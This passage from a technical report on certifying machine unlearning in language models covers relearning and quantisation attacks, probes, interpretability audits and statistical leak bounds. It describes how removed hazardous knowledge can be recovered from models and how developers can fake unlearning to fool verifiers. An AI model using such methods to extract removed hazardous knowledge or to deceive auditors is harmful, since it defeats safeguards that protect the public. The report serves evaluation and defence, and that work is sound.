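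The size of the recovery varies widely. Sadhu and colleagues report that the 2024 paper found recoveries of up to 83%, but in their own tests on WMDP biology, quantisation brought back only about five to seven percentage points. The unlearning methods that withstood quantisation had either barely changed the model or badly damaged its general knowledge.

Their alternative, MANSU, estimates which layers contribute most to answers about the forget set, then restricts unlearning to about 3% of the network's weights, avoiding those that matter most for the knowledge the model should keep. Finally, it enlarges any change that rounding would otherwise erase. Sadhu's team report that the model's accuracy on the forgotten material fell by another four points after quantisation, while its MMLU score stayed within three points of the original. They obtained similar results on a Qwen model of the same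 size.

MANSU's proof guarantees only that each altered weight will round to a new value in a particular four-bit format. It does not cover an attacker who fine-tunes the model. The software also estimates the gap between values only to within a factor of ten, so it may not deliver the exact guarantee. A certifier would do better to quantise the model and attack the result.

### Separating recovery from fresh teaching

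A relearning attack is hard to interpret if the training data contains the answers. Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on the valve's test report, and the model then gives the pressure as 340 bar. It may have recovered the figure or just learned it from the report.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two. They start from a strict definition of removal:

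I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer to a question, θ is the trained model's weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, the unlearned weights do not depend on the answer. In the valve example, if some models were trained in a world where the valve opens at 340 bar and others in a world where it opens at 350 bar, no one could tell the two groups apart after unlearning.

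Nobody can train models in both worlds, so Deeb and Roger estimate the information by an attack:

1. They collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some gives no help in guessing the rest.
2. They randomly divide the facts into a training group and a test group.
3. They unlearn both groups.
4. They fine-tune the model on the training group and question it about the test group.

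The fine-tuning cannot teach the test facts, because it never includes them. But if the model has learned to withhold a whole category of facts, practising some of them may make it stop withholding the others. The result is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts ÷ original model's accuracy on the test facts

Both models receive the same fine-tuning first. In each run, Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for training and 157 for testing, drawn from historical dates, MMLU or a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. All three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU, had a recovery rate of at least 88% for knowledge that Llama 3 had learned in its original training. The unlearning was mild enough to preserve the model's other abilities, but stronger unlearning often failed too.

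A control dataset paired invented people with random birthdays, which no model could have encountered before. After training on one group of these birthdays, a model that had never learned any of them scored at most 31.2% on the test group, where guessing would give 25%. The training facts therefore taught it almost nothing about the rest.

Deeb and Roger got a more surprising result when they taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, so accuracy after the attack was not far above guessing for those two. This evidence comes from one set of invented facts, but it suggests that knowledge added late in training may be easier to remove. If so, experiments that implant facts and then remove them make unlearning look more reliable than it is for a typical model. Easier removal would,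 however, help a project like Chandler, where the laboratories added their data to a finished model.

A low recovery rate does not prove removal either, because a model could hide each fact separately, so that training it on some would not recover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model. They trained it to 98% accuracy on birthdays, then changed only the later layers so that it withheld some people's birthdays and gave others. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, and their attack raised it to 83%. They caution that knowledge hidden in more natural ways might behave differently.

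The test also needs hundreds of independent facts. A classified archive may contain that many, but its facts often depend on one another, as the Corvane's pressure depends on the Delmar's. Deeb and Roger say the method is unsuitable for a skill such as programming, since practising one part of a skill improves the rest. A biosecurity official who wanted to know whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work would face the same problem.

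### A model that never learned the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed hazardous biology from the data before training. Their software flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list compiled from WMDP's collection of biology papers. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens and found no loss of ability outside biology.

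O'Brien's team fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed, a far longer attack than any in the unlearning experiments above. They report that the models resisted it, and that earlier protections had failed with less than a tenth as much training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

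This experiment helps interpret the results from Che's team. If a model that never learned the material struggles to acquire it in 10,000 steps, a model that regains it in 16 steps is almost certainly recovering something it already had. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different models and somewhat different questions, but the gap is more than 600-fold.

O'Brien and colleagues also found reasons to doubt that a rising score means a model has learned biology. A model can get 46% on WMDP biology by always choosing the longest answer, so further training could improve its score without adding any biology. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options together. They also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology. They expected the scores to fall, but the scores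 often rose. They suspect that the false texts made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

Filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts. Every combination of protections failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. But that attacker may gain little from the model, since they could read the abstract themselves.

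The attack budget is also smaller than it sounds. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at typical rental prices, but the example certificate for the valve allowed an attacker $100,000 of computing. It is unknown how well the filtered models would resist an attack on that scale.

### What the test would have to specify

These experiments suggest what an adaptive red-team test should fix before it begins. The developer would first hand over the final weights and agree not to change them, because a developer who sees the attacks could train the model to resist only those. An independent party would then divide the target facts into groups, and the testers would see only the training group. Their result would be

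excess recovery = A(certified model) − A(reference model)

where A is accuracy on the test facts after the strongest attack the team could devise within its budget. The reference model has never learned the target facts. Subtracting its score removes the effects of luck, hints and better test-taking, as long as the team attacks both models equally hard.

The budget should cover the same resources as recovery cost, plus the number of settings the testers may try. Deeb and Roger successfully attacked RepNoise, a method meant to make fine-tuning difficult, but they had to search longer for good settings than they did with other methods. A team that tries hundreds of settings on the certified model has to do the same on the reference model.

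Picking the best of many attempts also inflates the score, because some attempts do well by chance. Deeb and Roger chose their best settings on the same test questions they used to report results. A certifier could avoid this by choosing the attack on a third group of facts and running only that attack on the test group. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in their accuracy figures at up to 5.5 percentage points, so a test with the same number of questions could not enforce the two-point threshold in the valve certificate.

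A stopping rule prevents either side from ending the test when the results suit it. The model would fail as soon as an attack exceeded the threshold and did so again when repeated. It could pass only after the team had used its whole budget. The team would also have to report its failed attacks so that later teams could see what it had tried.

A certified model would need retesting whenever somebody published a new kind of attack. RMU's reported resistance to GCG lasted about six months. Developers may also need to retest when they move to larger models, since the main experiments described here used models with about eight billion weights or fewer. Che's team warn that other models may behave differently from the single Llama they studied. A certifier would have to run the attacks again on the 70-billion-weight Llama in Chandler rather than assume that the published numbers still held.

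### Could Common Criteria express the result?

Security evaluators already have a way to rate how hard an attack is. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Under version 3.1 of its evaluation manual, the Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation, evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points.

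| Factor | Examples of points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 10 for up to three months, 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
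| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made, 9 for several custom-made kinds |

An attack that scores 0 to 9 points is "basic", and a product that can be broken by one receives no rating for resistance. Attacks that score 10 to 13 are "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 are "moderate", and 20 to 24 are "high". A product gets the top rating only if every workable attack scores at least 25.

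For a model with published weights, access is unlimited and knowledge of the product is often public, so both score zero. An attack that used the whole budget in the valve certificate might take three months (10), experts in several fields (8) and specialised computing (4), for a total of 22, which is "high". Repeating the ten-example attack on RMU takes perhaps a day and some proficiency, for a total of 3.

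A rating on this scale can fall quickly. If an expert needed three months to discover the ten-example attack, the attack would score 16 at first. Once the expert published it with working code, it would score 3, even though the model had not changed.

This scoring system would be useful for describing the kind of attacker that a certificate covers, but it only roughly measures the resources needed to recover the knowledge. It has no factor for money or for the data an attacker needs. Computing would have to count as equipment, so ten hours and a month on the same rented processor might get the same equipment points and differ only in the time factor.

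A certifier must also compare the effort of recovering the fact from the model with the effort of learning it elsewhere, which Common Criteria does not do. The certifier could score both routes. Buying a Corvane valve and testing it on a bench might take a week (1 point), a proficient person (3) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 8. An attack on the model that scored 3 would clearly break the claim. If the totals were 8 and 9, the certifier would have to compare the actual data, computing, time and labour, because the points are rough judgements.

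### When every attack fails

A failed attack may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. For example, Łucki's team recovered much less knowledge after NPO than after RMU, and they suggest that NPO may remove knowledge more deeply. But they developed several of their attacks with RMU's weaknesses in mind, and a team that studied NPO as closely might have recovered more.

Before relying on attackers' failure to find knowledge in a model, a certifier can test the attackers, for example by giving them several models without saying which ones contain hidden facts. The certifier could prepare some of these models with Deeb and Roger's method, which teaches a model facts and then trains its later layers to withhold them. A team that can't recover the hidden facts should not certify that other facts are absent. The trial would also estimate the test's sensitivity, the probability that it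 detects knowledge that is present.

The hidden facts in the trial should resemble the target in how the model learned them and how the developer removed them. A team might easily recover birthdays added last week and still miss a valve pressure from a report used early in the model's training. Even a realistic trial can include only the ways of hiding facts that the certifier has thought of.

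## Interpretability audits

An interpretability audit examines a model's activations as it runs, so it can find knowledge that the model does not state. Red-teamers have to get the model to state the answer, whereas an auditor with white-box access can feed it a sentence about the Corvane valve, record the activations, and check whether they carry information about the valve's opening pressure, even if the model refuses to answer.

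Researchers have tested such audits on language models and on image classifiers. A result from an image classifier may not hold for a language model, so a certifier has to know which kind of network each result comes from.

### Training a probe

The simplest tool is a linear probe, which calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here z is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The result, p, is the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes.

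A probe needs many examples, so one valve is not enough. Suppose that public catalogues give the pressures of 600 valves, that a secret archive gives another 200, and that half of each group open above 300 bar. The auditor would then:

1. Give the model a neutral sentence about each valve, such as "Engineers inspected the Corvane valve", and record the activations at one layer.
2. Label each public valve 1 if it opens above 300 bar and 0 if it does not.
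3. Adjust w and b until p is close to the labels of the public valves.
4. Apply the finished probe to the 200 secret valves and count how often it is right.
5. Repeat the process for every layer, because a middle layer may hold information that the last layer lacks.

Guessing would give about 50%. The sentences never mention a pressure, so if the probe classifies 85% of the secret valves correctly, their pressures have left some trace. The trace could be in the model's weights or in the valves' names.

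### Checking the probe itself

A probe can score well without detecting any knowledge in the model. Each layer of an eight-billion-weight Llama produces 4,096 activations per token, and a linear probe has a weight for each one. A probe trained on 600 valves therefore has more weights than examples and can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Because accuracy on the training valves is not evidence of knowledge, auditors must test the probe on valves left out of its training.

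As another check, the auditor can give each valve a random label, train the same kind of probe, and test it on new sentences about the same valves. A high score shows that the probe can memorise the label of each valve. If the auditor had tested the real labels in the same way, they would then have to discount that result.

Neither check rules out that the probe is relying on the valves' names. If manufacturers put "HP" in the names of high-pressure valves, a probe could use those letters to predict pressure in any model that reads English. The auditor therefore runs the same procedure on a reference model that never learned the secret pressures, and subtracts the probe's accuracy on that model from its accuracy on the certified model, as in the red-team test.

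The comparison has to use facts that the developer did not use for unlearning. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) found, using invented facts, that matching a retrained model on a fixed set of tests can favour methods that retain held-out knowledge.

The auditor should also probe the original model, before unlearning. If probing cannot recover the pressures from that model, failing to recover them from the certified model is no evidence that they are absent. The auditor should train a new probe for each model, because unlearning may rearrange the activations so that a probe trained on the original no longer works even though the information is still there.

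### Measuring what unlearning left behind

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) ran the most detailed audit of this kind on language models in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. They tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with seven to nine billion weights, and two smaller models, on the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks. After each of five unlearning methods, linear probes could still predict from a model's activations whether a passage belonged to the forget set, so the methods had changed the models' outputs without removing every trace of the forgotten data.

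They measure the trace in bits of mutual information, the quantity in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. If half the passages come from the forget set, finding out whether a given passage does takes one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The activations can carry anywhere from zero bits, if they are unrelated to the answer, to one bit, if they determine it. A probe that is right 90% of the time shows that they carry at least 0.53 bits.

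The amount left after unlearning doesn't show how much was there before. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the two models with partial information decomposition, which divides the information according to where it is available:

I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

I(Y; U) = new information + residual knowledge

An audit can compare how much information a model's activations contain, before and after unlearning, about whether a passage belongs to the forget set. Residual knowledge is the information found in the activations of both the original and unlearned models. Unlearned knowledge is the information found only in the original model's activations. If the original model's activations contain 0.8 bits and share 0.3 of them with the unlearned model's, unlearning has removed 0.5 bits.

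The audit estimates the shared part by training one probe on each model's last layer and penalising the pair whenever their predictions differ. Whatever the probes can predict while agreeing counts as residual knowledge. The results are for the eight-billion-weight Llama on the TOFU benchmark. Forget quality is TOFU's measure of how closely a model resembles one trained without the forget set.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge |
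|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 bits | 0.32 bits |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 bits | 0.26 bits |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 bits | 0.14 bits |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 bits |

With an even split, a test that is right about 86% of the time carries 0.41 bits, and one that is right about 66% of the time carries 0.08 bits. The retrained model is the control, and its near-zero score shows that the probes were not simply recognising the forgotten authors' names or the style of the passages.

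Forget quality and residual knowledge can rank unlearning methods differently. On Gemma, RMU had a lower forget quality score than NPO (0.56 against 0.73) but left less residual knowledge (0.07 bits against 0.23).

The absolute figures are rough. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total for every method, because the total describes the original model, but for Llama the total is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU. The ranking of the five methods is more trustworthy, since it was the same on all five models and both benchmarks.

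Residual knowledge also helped to predict which models an attacker could break. Goel and colleagues ran two attacks that Łucki's team had developed. One trains the model further on a few harmless examples, and the other removes a direction from its activations. Residual knowledge correlated with the success of the training attack at 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model family, and with the success of the other attack at 0.45 to 0.56. The correlations for a strong membership inference test were lower, at 0.39 to 0.51 for the training attack and 0.24 to 0.44 for the other. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, residual knowledge accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in the attacks' success. An auditor could use residual knowledge to decide which models to attack first, but it predicts success too weakly to replace the attacks.

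Goel and colleagues also suggest using the probes to block questions about poorly forgotten material. On Llama after RMU, this raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. But the software needs activations from both the original and unlearned models for every question, so the operator has to keep the original, which still contains everything it learned.

### Faking the outputs

The developer controls what the model returns, so a dishonest one can produce the outputs an auditor expects without unlearning anything. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) presents two methods for doing this with image classifiers.

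If a client asks for a whole category to be removed, such as one person's face, the developer retrains only the classifier's final layer, so that it spreads its probabilities almost evenly for pictures from that category and classifies everything else as before. The rest of the network is unchanged and still recognises the face. If the client wants particular pictures removed, the developer leaves the whole network unchanged and keeps a list of those pictures. When somebody submits one, the developer's system returns a stored answer that the model had given for a similar picture it was never trained on.

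Zhou and colleagues tried both tricks on three verifiers that look only at outputs. One checks accuracy, another uses membership inference, and the third compares the model's answers before and after the supposed removal. The fake category removals deceived the verifiers in 97.0% of audits on average, and the fake picture removals in 97.7%. The lowest rate of deception across the three image collections was 94.2%. On one of the networks, honest retraining took about 20 minutes, while the tricks took nine seconds and one second.

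Language models have a similar weakness. Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from the score that a model gives the forgotten answer just before it chooses a word, which divides the odds of that answer by about 22,000. This change passed every check in their set in 12 of 45 cases, across five families of open models. The checks ran the models without training them further.

### Looking for movement inside

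Zhou and colleagues' alternative is to compare the activations of the original and supposedly unlearned classifiers when both receive the same pictures. It uses four measures:

- whether different units become active
- whether the list of activations points in a different direction
- whether a picture has different nearest neighbours among up to 10,000 reference pictures
- whether it has moved away from reference pictures of its own category

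Any further training shifts activations, so the verifier also measures the shift on images the developer was supposed to keep and checks whether activations shifted more on the supposedly forgotten ones. It then shuffles the images between the two groups 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. At least two of the four measures must show a larger difference than chance would explain.

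This verifier was right in 98.9% of audits of category removals and 94.9% of audits of picture removals, averaged over six unlearning methods. It also rejected at least 99.5% of the fakes. Without the comparison with retained pictures, its accuracy fell to 84.2% for category removals and 77.4% for picture removals.

In calculating these percentages, Zhou and colleagues count a decision as right if the verifier accepts a model on which somebody ran an unlearning method. They don't separately establish that the method removed the information. The verifier detects changes in the model, but information can survive those changes. RMU, for example, moves a language model's activations a long way by design, and Łucki's team still recovered the knowledge it was meant to remove.

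The verifier can also miss incomplete removals. When Zhou and colleagues removed only three-quarters of the requested data, it accepted 84.2% of the category removals and 64.7% of the picture removals. It was also less accurate on small requests. The main tests of picture removal covered a tenth of the training set, but accuracy fell to 80.6% when the request covered only 1%, or about 500 pictures. A laboratory's request to remove one test report would be far smaller.

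Zhou and colleagues argue that a developer would find it hard to fake the internal evidence, but they did not test this. Part of their argument is that the most direct way to make convincing activations is to carry out real unlearning and copy the result, which saves the developer nothing. That should discourage a company that wants to avoid the expense of unlearning, but it matters less to someone who wants to smuggle a secret out and will pay for the computing. All of these experiments used image classifiers, and Zhou and colleagues leave generative models for later work.

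### Honest-looking logs and failed certificates

A developer can retrain a model without the deleted records and still keep information from them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, describe a method for labeled data, such as pictures sorted into categories. The developer replaces each deleted record in the original training batches with the most similar retained record that has the same label. Each training step then moves the weights in nearly the same direction as in the original training.

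This trick is harder to catch than the forged logs that Thudi and colleagues described, which rely on the auditor tolerating small discrepancies. Here there need not be any discrepancies, because the developer really performs every step in the log. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes a cryptographic definition of verifiable unlearning, but proving the log accurate would not expose this trick, since the log is already true. An auditor could prevent the trick by choosing the batches at random. It also seems a poor way to hide a figure like 340 bar, because it works only if some retained document teaches the model nearly the same thing.

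Unlearning methods with formal guarantees can also fail an audit. *Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on six datasets. Retraining and fine-tuning could unlearn the data. Methods that deliberately worsen the model's performance on the data to be forgotten damaged the model without achieving true unlearning. Methods that use the curvature of the training error to calculate a correction also failed, even when they were formally certified.

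If a network fails an audit despite a theorem's guarantee, either the theorem's assumptions did not fit the network or the audit measured something the guarantee does not cover. The first explanation is plausible, because the proof for Guo and colleagues' curvature method does not apply to deep networks. A certifier should check that the proof applies to the network in question before relying on ε and δ.

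Ye and colleagues tested their audit on both images and text, including house numbers, images of skin cancer and two collections of news articles. They report that it also works on large language models and resists attempts to fake unlearning. Unlike the probes described above, it needs no retrained reference model, which is a practical advantage.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe can only answer the question its labels pose. Sparse autoencoders let an auditor look at a model's activations without choosing a question first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few patterns, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Its training minimises

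‖z − ẑ‖² + λ · (sum of the pattern strengths)

where ẑ is the rebuilt list of activations and λ sets how strongly training favours using few patterns. Many of the resulting patterns correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic. An auditor could look for patterns that respond to missile valves in the original model and check whether they still respond in the certified one.

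The result would be suggestive at best. The autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, and a secret could be in the part it leaves out. The dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. A dictionary trained on ordinary web pages is unlikely to have a pattern for one valve's opening pressure, and a general pattern for valves would stay active in a model that had lost only that figure.

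Circuit analysis looks for the parts of a network that produce an answer. The auditor gives the original model two sentences, one about the Corvane valve and one about the Delmar, then copies one component's activations from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from 170 bar to 340, that component carries information about which pressure to give. Repeating this for other components traces how the model gets from the valve's name to the pressure. The auditor can then check whether the same components have the same function in the certified model.

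Tracing how a model produces an answer gives stronger evidence than a probe, because it shows that the model uses the information. But it requires an answer to trace, and an unlearned model may no longer give one. Disabling the traced route also does not rule out other routes to the same answer. Tracing is probably most useful for finding a way to restore the answer. "An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety" (Łucki et al., 2024) does something close to this in its attack on the activations of a model unlearned with RMU.

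### Two ways to misread a probe

A probe that finds nothing does not show that the knowledge is absent. The unlearning method RMU left the least residual knowledge in every model that Goel and colleagues tested. But after RMU, Deeb and Roger's attack still worked on birthdays they had added by fine-tuning, which is also how TOFU adds its fictional authors. One possible reason is that Goel and colleagues measured residual knowledge at the last layer, and RMU may leave the knowledge in earlier ones.

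Their estimate is also a lower bound, as they acknowledge. A more complex probe might extract more. Some information would escape any probe, such as a figure that a dishonest developer had encrypted in the weights. And activations depend on the input, so an auditor who uses ordinary sentences will miss a fact that only an unusual prompt activates.

A probe that finds a trace of forgotten material does not show that anyone could use it. The trace may reveal only that a passage was in the forget set, not what it said. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) tried several ways of drawing forgotten material out of language models. These recovered a good deal about the real people in the RWKU benchmark but had minimal effect on TOFU, where Goel and colleagues' probes found traces after every unlearning method. The two sets of experiments differ in other ways, but a trace of membership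 can evidently remain where text is hard to recover.

Unlearning can leave a mark that a probe picks up. Sun, Wei and Zou (2026), in *SMI*, prove that records a model has unlearned occupy different positions in its activation space from records it never saw. They conclude that membership tests, which treat the two as alike, make unlearning look more successful than it was. An auditor using a probe could make the opposite error by mistaking the mark of the unlearning procedure for surviving knowledge.

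Researchers disagree about whether unlearning should leave a detectable trace in the model. Goel and colleagues treat it as a failure if a probe can pick out the forget set from the unlearned model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) instead treats a clear difference between how a model has changed on forgotten and on retained data as the evidence that deletion took place. None of the eleven existing methods it tested provided that evidence while also forgetting well, keeping the model useful and resisting membership inference. The paper proposes training the model after unlearning to make the difference larger, while hiding it from ordinary users. A certifier would want to know whether a developer could add the same signal to a model that had forgotten nothing.

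How much a positive result matters depends on the claim. A trace of membership is direct evidence against retraining equivalence, because it distinguishes the model from its reference, but it is weak evidence that the model contains the valve's pressure. A positive result from the probe trained on public valves is more serious, because the probe recovers the secret itself. Anyone with the weights could train the same probe, so a short figure would already have leaked, even if the model could never output it. For a practical skill such as growing a pathogen, a probe that recognised a few relevant terms would be much weaker evidence of danger.

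### What an auditor could sign

An auditor can more easily justify refusing a certificate than granting one. If probes recover the secret pressures from the model under audit, and do so again for new valves, but cannot recover them from the reference model, then the claim that the knowledge is absent from the audited model's weights fails. The auditor need not show that the probes were the best available, because better ones would only find more.

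If the probes find nothing, the auditor can sign a description of the search. With invented numbers, it might read: "We trained linear probes on all 80 layers of the model with this fingerprint. Their accuracy in identifying which of 200 secret valves open above 300 bar was 52%, compared with 51% for the reference model and 88% for the model before unlearning. We did not try other kinds of probe or repeat the test after further training." The 88% shows that the method could find the knowledge when it was there.

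That statement is evidence for an absence certificate, but the auditor could not honestly shorten it to "the model does not contain the pressures". Even the longer version assumes, as Zhou and colleagues do, that the auditor ran the model on trusted equipment. If the developer supplied the activations instead, it could invent them.

The auditor's materials also need protection, because checking the probe requires the secret pressures, and a probe that works on the original model can be used to extract them. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) points out that curious auditors can infer sensitive properties of a model and its training data even with limited access. For classified data, the laboratory would have to guard the audit records and finished probes as carefully as the weights.

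## Statistical confidence bounds

If a tester draws prompts at random from a defined collection and none of the model's answers disclose the target knowledge, the tester can calculate an upper limit on how often the model discloses it. This limit is never zero, but it falls as the number of trials grows. Its meaning depends on what the tester counts as a trial.

### The bound for zero leaks

Suppose a certifier draws n prompts about the Corvane valve from such a collection, and the model discloses the secret pressure in a fraction p of all such trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n come back clean is

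(1 − p)^n

A model that leaks often would be unlikely to produce a clean run. The certifier picks a small probability α, usually 5%, and finds the leak rate at which a clean run would have exactly that probability:

(1 − p)^n = α

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate p at which a clean run would have had a 5% chance of happening. If the true rate were higher than p, that chance would be less than 5%. For 3,000 clean answers, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3 divided by n, where n is the number of clean answers.

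A model that leaks in 0.1% of trials would still leak about ten times in 10,000 queries. To lower the bound to one expected leak in 10,000 queries, the certifier would need about 30,000 answers with no leaks. A bound of one in a billion would require about three billion.

Common safety tests are much smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of prompts that test whether models produce harmful output. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench 59% of the time. The largest set has 2,100 prompts, so a clean result on it gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate. Seven of the eight sets are big enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none can rule out 0.1%.

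A test that allows for failures needs more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns software agents trained by trial and error, gives the number needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%: 45 if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. The tester has to choose one of these plans in advance. Someone who responds to failures by extending the test from 45 trials to 77 and then to 105 gets three chances to pass a bad model, so the risk of error is above 10%.

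*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that recalculates, as testing proceeds, an upper limit on the probability that the next input will cause a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. With high probability, the limit holds at every point in the test, so the tester can check the results at any time and stop once the limit falls below a threshold fixed beforehand. In its basic form, the method needs inputs drawn independently from one source.

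### Asking once and asking many times

Many unlearning tests ask each question once and make the model choose the most probable token at every step, a setting called greedy decoding. The model then gives the same answer every time the question is repeated. Deployed models usually draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Suppose an unlearned model answers a question about the Corvane valve with "I don't know" 97% of the time and "340 bar" 3% of the time. Greedy decoding will never produce the figure, but a user who asks 100 times has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

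*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposes sampling many answers to each question and calculating an upper bound on the leak rate with Clopper and Pearson's 1934 formula. The formula handles any number of leaks and reduces to 1 − α^(1/n) when n answers contain no leaks. For example, three leaks in 100 answers give a 95% upper bound of about 7.6%.

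One test of these bounds used a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the question's keyword. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning looked successful. With sampling, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. Because these are upper bounds, the share of questions that leak that often is probably smaller, but sampling did produce correct answers that the greedy test had missed.

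Scholten and colleagues also give a bound for partial leaks, which a tester scores anywhere from 0 to 1. It limits the probability that an answer reveals more than a fraction x of the secret, for every x at once, by adding

ε = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

to the share of sampled answers that did so. With 1,024 answers and α = 5%, ε is 3.8%, so the bound can never fall below that. If the certifier decides in advance what counts as disclosure and scores each answer yes or no, 1,024 clean answers give a bound of 0.3%. A precise rule for recognising disclosure therefore saves a great deal of testing.

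In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how leaks accumulate as a user repeats a question. They drew 200 answers to each question, estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would reveal the fact, and averaged that chance over the questions. The table shows their results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

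| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the fictional authors | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model never saw the fictional authors, yet on 62% of the questions at least one of its 128 answers was judged correct. Some of the questions are easy to guess, such as which field an author writes about, and the judge may be lenient. NPO's score of 74.5% is only about 12 points above the retrained model's, which complicates Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting.

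The last row shows RULE, the paper's own method. It samples answers from the model during unlearning, picks out the ones that leak, and trains the model to avoid them too. It clearly works for preventing disclosure. But a model that scores 4% where an ignorant one scores 62% has learned to avoid the right answers, and those results cannot show whether the facts are still in its weights.

The results also depend on how much randomness the software allows. One common setting, top-p, limits the choice of each token to the most probable ones whose combined probability reaches p. On TOFU, repeating the question made little difference with p at 0.2, but the leaks rose steeply with p at 1. A company that runs the model on its own servers can fix this setting, but anyone who downloads the weights can change it, so a certificate for a published model would have to cover the most revealing setting.

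### Three thousand answers or thirty questions

A tester learns less from repeated answers to the same question than from the same number of answers to different questions. If every TOFU question had leaked at NPO's average rate of 20.6%, almost all would have leaked within 128 answers. About a quarter did not, so the leak rate must vary widely between questions.

If 3,000 clean answers come from 30 random questions asked 100 times each, there are only 30 independent trials, and the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. The certifier can then claim that at most 9.5% of the questions in the collection would produce a leak within 100 attempts. This is a much weaker claim than a leak rate of at most 0.1%, which is the bound that 3,000 independent trials would give.

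The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to publish guidance on this kind of problem. Its *New Report*, which announces the publication AI 800-3, lists three common faults in how evaluators analyse benchmark results: they rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance, or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. NIST tried a statistical model on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. This model estimates how hard each question is and how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, and it can estimate accuracy beyond the questions tested.

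A draft companion document, AI 800-2, was open for comment until the end of March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages: choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results. Both documents are about benchmark scores. A certifier could borrow their methods for handling repeated and unequal questions, but an absence certificate needs a limit on rare events, which an average score does not provide.

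### How vets certify freedom from disease

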